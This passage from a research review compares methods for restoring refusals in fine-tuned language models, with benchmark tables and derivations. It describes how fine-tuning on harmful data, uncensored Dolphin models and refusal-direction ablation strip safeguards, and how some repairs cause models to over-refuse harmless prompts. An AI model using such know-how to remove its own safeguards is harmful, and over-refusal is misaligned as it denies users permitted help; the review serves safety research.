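| Llama 3 8B, merged | 89.9 | 69.3 | 8.29 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 78.1 | 74.7 | 7.55 |
| Mistral 7B, harmlessness training only | 85.4 | 69.5 | 7.43 |
| Mistral 7B, best data mixture | 81.9 | 75.3 | 7.56 |
| Mistral 7B, merged | 84.3 | 80.3 | 7.71 |

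In Llama, the merge raised the combined harmlessness score by more than a third. All of the gain came from fewer unnecessary refusals, and safety fell slightly. The best data mixture reduced unnecessary refusals less than the merge did, but kept safety and answer quality higher.

Yang and colleagues also report that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other. In the separate scores, however, honesty training made both models safer on Salad-Bench but lowered their OR-Bench scores, from 27.0 to 22.0 in Llama and from 74.7 to 60.8 in Mistral. Learning to admit uncertainty may have made the models more willing to decline in general, which would fit the link Lim and colleagues found between admitting ignorance and refusing harmful requests.

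The Mistral merge improved on the original model in all three tests in the table. It kept most of the safety gained from harmlessness training and also answered more of the harmless prompts. A model can therefore become safer without becoming less willing to help. MT-Bench doesn't test format or length constraints separately, so it's unclear whether the merged model followed those any better.

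## Can refusals be restored without losing instruction-following?

Merging can give a model refusals that another model learned. Researchers have also tried to restore refusals that fine-tuning weakened. If the refusals return and the model still keeps to word limits and formats, then refusal behaviour can change without changing instruction-following. Many repair studies don't check whether the model still follows such instructions, only whether it still performs the task it was fine-tuned for.

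### One refusal example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired fine-tuned models by training them for ten epochs on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines and recommends following security guidelines. The researchers chose the example from 256 refusals by searching for one that would make the repaired model respond to harmful requests like the original model and to task prompts like the fine-tuned one. The search therefore already favoured an example with few side effects on the task.

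The table shows some of the results, with harmful compliance measured on 330 requests.

| Model and training data | Harmful compliance, original → fine-tuned → repaired | Task score, fine-tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, conversation summaries | 1.5% → 30.9% → 0.0% | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 harmful examples | 1.5% → 95.5% → 0.0% | not applicable |
| Mistral 7B, conversation summaries | 23.6% → 45.2% → 18.5% | 62.4 → 62.4 |
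| Mistral 7B, 100 harmful examples | 23.6% → 98.5% → 16.4% | not applicable |
| Qwen2.5 7B, conversation summaries | 12.1% → 33.9% → 10.3% | 73.9 → 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 100 harmful examples | 12.1% → 98.8% → 10.0% | not applicable |

General benchmark scores hardly changed either. After training on database queries, Llama 2 7B complied with 15.4% of harmful requests, and the repair reduced this to zero. Its MMLU score went from 45.78 to 45.76 and its MT-Bench score from 7.15 to 7.16. The repair also worked on GPT-4.1, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples.

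Zhang and colleagues did not run IFEval, and MT-Bench, with only 80 questions, is a weak substitute.

The repaired models in the table also complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals had, so the repair did more than reverse the damage. They may also refuse more harmless prompts. The repair changed how the models refuse, too. When asked how to make a pipe bomb, the original Llama 3.1 explained that such devices are illegal and dangerous. The repaired version gave a one-sentence refusal and recommended following safety guidelines, much like its training example. At least in wording, the model had learned a new refusal instead of recovering the old one.

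Some refusal examples restored safety better than others. In a Llama 2 model that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests, two general refusals brought the rate to zero, while a refusal to write malware left it at 16.4%. Using more examples did little to improve safety and noticeably lowered the task score.

Guo and colleagues also found that 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals in a model they had fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples. But *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that further safety training raised unsafety scores in some cases, possibly because it disturbed safeguards that were still working.

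### What a low-rank gradient means

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by the shape of the safety gradient. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, which shows how changing each weight would change the loss. A singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple pieces:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u, and a size σ. A gradient is approximately low-rank if a few pieces make up nearly all of it. The 20 largest pieces of the safety gradient, out of thousands, held between 86% and 95% of its energy (the sum of the squared sizes). Applying only these 20 pieces to the weights restored refusals.

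A short example has a low-rank gradient whatever it teaches, however. If xₜ is a matrix's input at token t, and δₜ shows how the loss changes with the matrix's output there, then

G = Σ δₜxₜᵀ

Each token adds at most one to the gradient's rank, so a 40-token example gives a gradient of rank 40 at most, whether or not it teaches refusal. Zhang and colleagues report energy shares only for safety gradients, so their figures don't show that refusal is unusually simple.

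Their comparison of one refusal's gradient with the average gradient over all 256 is more informative. They measured how far the directions of the two gradients overlap, using the same kind of measure that Ponkshe and colleagues used for weight updates. For two general refusals, the overlap was 0.84 to 0.94 in the four open models. A third scored 0.75 in Llama 2 and at least 0.83 in the others. One refusal therefore changes the weights along much the same directions as many refusals, which helps to explain why extra examples add so little.

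This comparison again lacks a harmless example as a control. Refusals are short, use the same chat template and open with similar words, and any of these similarities could raise the overlap. The measure also ignores whether a change goes forwards or backwards along a direction. Zhang and colleagues describe the main safety directions as nearly opposite to those of harmful training, so both kinds of training change the model along nearly the same directions, but with opposite signs.

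They also prove that, under certain assumptions, each training step reduces the remaining loss by at least a fixed proportion:

L(next step) − L(best) ≤ (1 − μη) (L(now) − L(best))

Here η is the learning rate and μ describes how steeply the loss falls. The number of steps depends on the effective rank of the loss's curvature, not the number of weights, which fits the finding that Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs. But the proof covers only how quickly a model learns the example, and doesn't explain why learning to refuse one request restores refusals of others.

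### Projecting the update

Other methods need no refusal example because they edit the weight update from fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues introduced one of these, SafeLoRA, in 2024. It starts from the alignment update, V (the chat model's weights minus the base model's), and uses it to build a matrix:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

For each layer, SafeLoRA projects the LoRA update ΔW onto the directions in which post-training changed the model, giving CΔW. If the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW is below a chosen threshold, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. This assumes that the part of the update along those directions is safe. Ponkshe and colleagues found evidence against that assumption, since those directions carried harmful changes at least as readily as useful ones.

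SafeLoRA may instead help by making the update smaller. C can shrink the update even along the chosen directions, which an exact projection would leave at full strength. For example, suppose V has two directions with sizes 0.8 and 0.6, so that ‖V‖ is 1. C then multiplies the update along them by 0.64 and 0.36. A useful control would be to shrink the whole update equally in every direction.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA. The table gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers. They reported the most accurate checkpoint for LoRA, and both the safest and the most accurate checkpoints for SafeLoRA.

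| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Llama 8B, Science10k | 74.1%, 3.6% | 67.7%, 3.3% | 69.9%, 6.7% |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 72.8%, 8.5% | 78.1%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Qwen 8B, Science10k | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

The effect of restoring refusals on accuracy varies widely. On GSM8K, the most accurate version of Llama 8B lost less than a point of accuracy and gave less than half as many harmful answers, while the safest version lost most of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning (the original model scored 45.9%). Qwen 4B improved in both accuracy and safety, but Qwen 8B got worse in both after training on Science10k.

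SafeLoRA also repaired some of the models that had begun answering open-ended questions with a single letter. For Qwen 4B trained on ARC, measured harmfulness was 48.7% with LoRA and 4.5% with the safest SafeLoRA version, while accuracy was only two points lower with SafeLoRA. Much of the drop in measured harmfulness probably came from the model answering properly again, since the judge often marked one-letter answers as unsafe. Refusal and instruction-following can recover together because a repair removes damage they share.

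### Merging selected layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use SafeLoRA's similarity test to choose which layers to repair, but they repair them differently. They train a second copy of the model on safety examples. Where a layer fails the test, they mix the two copies' updates:

ΔW(merged) = αΔW(task) + (1 − α)ΔW(safety)

The other layers keep their task updates unchanged. The best results came from merging about half of the adapted layers and giving the task update most of the weight, typically 70% to 80%.

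This study measured both IFEval scores and harmful answers. The table covers the models that the researchers fine-tuned on GSM8K. Each cell gives the scores of the original, fine-tuned and repaired models.

| Model | IFEval | Harmful answers (DirectHarm) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.3 → 40.0 → 40.3 | 5.0% → 27.8% → 7.5% | 22.7% → 27.4% → 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 → 78.1 → 78.3 | 11.3% → 28.3% → 8.8% | 73.8% → 78.2% → 78.5% |
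| Qwen2 7B | 56.0 → 55.8 → 55.9 | 18.2% → 25.3% → 8.2% | 58.4% → 70.1% → 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4 → 71.8 → 71.9 | 14.2% → 22.1% → 10.1% | 54.6% → 77.0% → 78.4% |

In Llama 3.1, harmful answers rose by 17 points during fine-tuning and fell by almost 20 during the repair, while the IFEval score moved by only 0.2 points each way, or about one of its 541 prompts. Models trained on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, showed the same pattern. This is good behavioural evidence that safety can weaken and return while a model's ability to follow checkable constraints stays almost the same.

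In the same tests, SafeLoRA left IFEval scores within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned models' scores. Another repair, RESTA, subtracts the task vector of a deliberately harmful model, and it lowered IFEval scores by at most about a point. But RESTA also cut Qwen2.5's GSM8K accuracy from 77.0% to 56.3%, close to the original model's 54.6%. A model can therefore keep its IFEval score while losing nearly everything it learned in fine-tuning.

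The MMLU scores in this study are less useful because a score already at chance can't show further damage. Llama 2 scored about 23% throughout, below the 25% expected from guessing, although Zhang and colleagues measured 45.8% for the same model.

The choice of layers seems to matter. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far their weights had moved instead of by the similarity test, Llama 3.1's GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its answers were still harmful. The directions of post-training may therefore help locate the layers that need repair, even if they aren't reserved for safety. But the two rules may also have selected different numbers of layers.

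### Protecting the refusal directions

*RefusalGuard* describes a way to prevent the loss of refusals in the first place. The method freezes the original weights and learns small edits to the model's activations. Before training, the researchers find several refusal directions in the original model. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h′ is the activation after an edit, and P keeps only the part along the refusal directions. Training penalizes changes only along these directions, so the model can learn freely in all others.

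After ordinary LoRA training on OpenOrca, a general instruction-tuning dataset, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.7% on held-out questions, and attacks succeeded 35% to 40% of the time on three sets of harmful requests. With RefusalGuard, it scored 80.4%, and attacks succeeded about 5% of the time. The model could therefore learn most of the task without moving far along the refusal directions, which is evidence against strong entanglement in activations.

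The evidence is limited because the score measures whether answers are correct, not whether they meet constraints. It is also not entirely clear what the questions were, because the paper cites OpenRCA, a benchmark about software failures, as its source for OpenOrca.

LoRA and RefusalGuard differ in more than the penalty, so a test that varied only the penalty's weight, λ, gives a clearer measure of its effect. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 cut successful attacks from 41% to 12% and lowered the task score from 78.1% to 77.2%. Raising it to 0.5 cut successful attacks to 7% but lowered the task score to 74.9%.

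The method reduced accuracy more when the training data consisted of ten harmful examples. Llama's accuracy was then 9 points lower on GSM8K and 6.5 points lower on OpenOrca than with LoRA. The model could not have learned mathematics from those ten examples, so the penalty had no such learning to block, and this loss may come from editing the activations in general.

### Adding the refusal direction back

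Arditi and colleagues removed refusals permanently by taking the refusal direction out of the weights. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, do the opposite. Their method, rank-one safety injection, changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + αsw̄ᵀ

where s is the refusal direction and w̄ is the average of the matrix's rows. For an input x, this adds α(w̄ · x)s to the output. Since w̄ · x is just the average of the numbers that the matrix would have written anyway, the size of the push doesn't depend directly on whether the request is harmful.

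The researchers tested this on four Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. They measured how often the models responded safely to 550 harmful requests and how often they complied with 512 Alpaca instructions.

| Dolphin model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Compliance with Alpaca instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% → 46.0% | 100.0% → 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% → 86.0% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
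| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% → 92.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |

The recovery is less complete than it looks in the table. The repaired Llama 3.1 8B answered all 550 harmful requests safely, but HarmBench attacks still succeeded 47.2% of the time, down from 54.7%.

The Dolphin models refused so little that the researchers had to calculate the direction using a system prompt that told the models to reject harmful requests. They removed the prompt before testing, and the direction still caused refusals. This suggests that refusing when instructed and refusing by default share some machinery in the models' activations, although the direction also reflects the difference between harmful and harmless requests. A direction calculated without the system prompt made three of the four models less safe. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in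 Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes taking the direction from the model before fine-tuning instead.

Most knowledge scores barely changed, but TruthfulQA scores rose in all four Dolphin models and all nine ordinary chat models tested. Ablating the refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores, so that direction very likely also affects how readily a model contradicts a false premise.

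### Repairs that refuse too much

A repair that pushes every prompt towards refusal can make a model refuse harmless prompts that look harmful, even if it doesn't affect ordinary requests. For example, suppose a model refuses when its refusal reading is above 1. After fine-tuning, the reading is 0.7 for harmful requests, 0.1 for ordinary requests and 0.6 for a question about killing a computer process. Adding 0.5 to every reading restores refusals of harmful requests (1.2) and keeps ordinary requests below the threshold (0.6), but the model now also refuses the question (1.1).

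IFEval and Alpaca contain few prompts of this last kind, so neither would reveal the problem. XSTest's harmless prompts would, but none of the repair studies used them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only XSTest's harmful prompts.

| Repair | Tested with IFEval? | Tested for over-refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal example | No | Only through task scores |
| SafeLoRA | Yes, in the *SafeMERGE* study | No |
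| SafeMERGE | Yes | No |
| RefusalGuard | No | No |
| Rank-one safety injection | No | On ordinary Alpaca instructions |

Some results suggest that restoring refusals can cause over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues applied the low-rank safety update directly, strengths between about 1.0 and 1.2 restored refusals without lowering the task score. Above 1.2, the model began refusing its own task prompts, which were requests for database queries. A model that refuses such ordinary requests has probably already started refusing more ambiguous ones. Rank-one injection also reduced compliance with Alpaca instructions in the smallest ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%.

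*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also reports restoring refusals after fine-tuning on an instruction dataset, but it measures usefulness with tests such as MMLU and BoolQ. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tries to reduce over-refusal by training on harmless prompts that share the features that trigger refusals, and it measures refusal rates on harmless prompts by counting refusal phrases.

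### Separate weights or a restored connection?

Cheap repairs seem to contradict the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that no part of the weights is reserved for safety. But an update can be selective without having weights to itself, because its effect depends on the input. Suppose training on one token of a refusal changes a matrix by −ηδxᵀ. For a new input z, the output changes by

−η (x · z) δ

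If x is (1, 0), another harmful request is (0.9, 0.4) and a request for a haiku is (0.1, 1), the update affects the second harmful request nine times as strongly as the haiku request, even though both pass through the same weights.

Training on a single refusal can restore many others if the model still represents harmful requests in similar ways to one another. Probes show that models still recognise harm after fine-tuning on harmless data. An example about security checks can then teach the model how to respond to requests about bombs and fraud because it already groups them together, though the example alone couldn't teach it that they are harmful.

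Another of Zhang and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. In it, a user asks to hear something bad, and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question. The reply doesn't mention harm, but training on this example lowered Llama 3.1's compliance with harmful requests from 95.5% to zero. The researchers give no task scores for this version, so the model may also have learned to reject harmless requests.

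The Dolphin results are also easier to explain if harm recognition survives. The injected push doesn't directly depend on harm, yet without a system prompt, the repaired Qwen model gave safe answers to 86% of harmful requests and still followed nearly all the Alpaca instructions. Something else in the model must still have distinguished the two sets of prompts, although it may have relied on their wording rather than on whether they were harmful.

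The ease of these repairs is therefore better evidence that fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests than that refusal has its own weights. Training a fine-tuned model to answer one harmful request with an arbitrary response, such as a remark about the weather, would help to separate the two explanations. If the remark spread to other harmful requests as easily as a refusal does, the repair would need only harm recognition and a response to attach to it. If refusals spread much more easily, the model probably still has a refusal mechanism that a single example of refusal reactivates.
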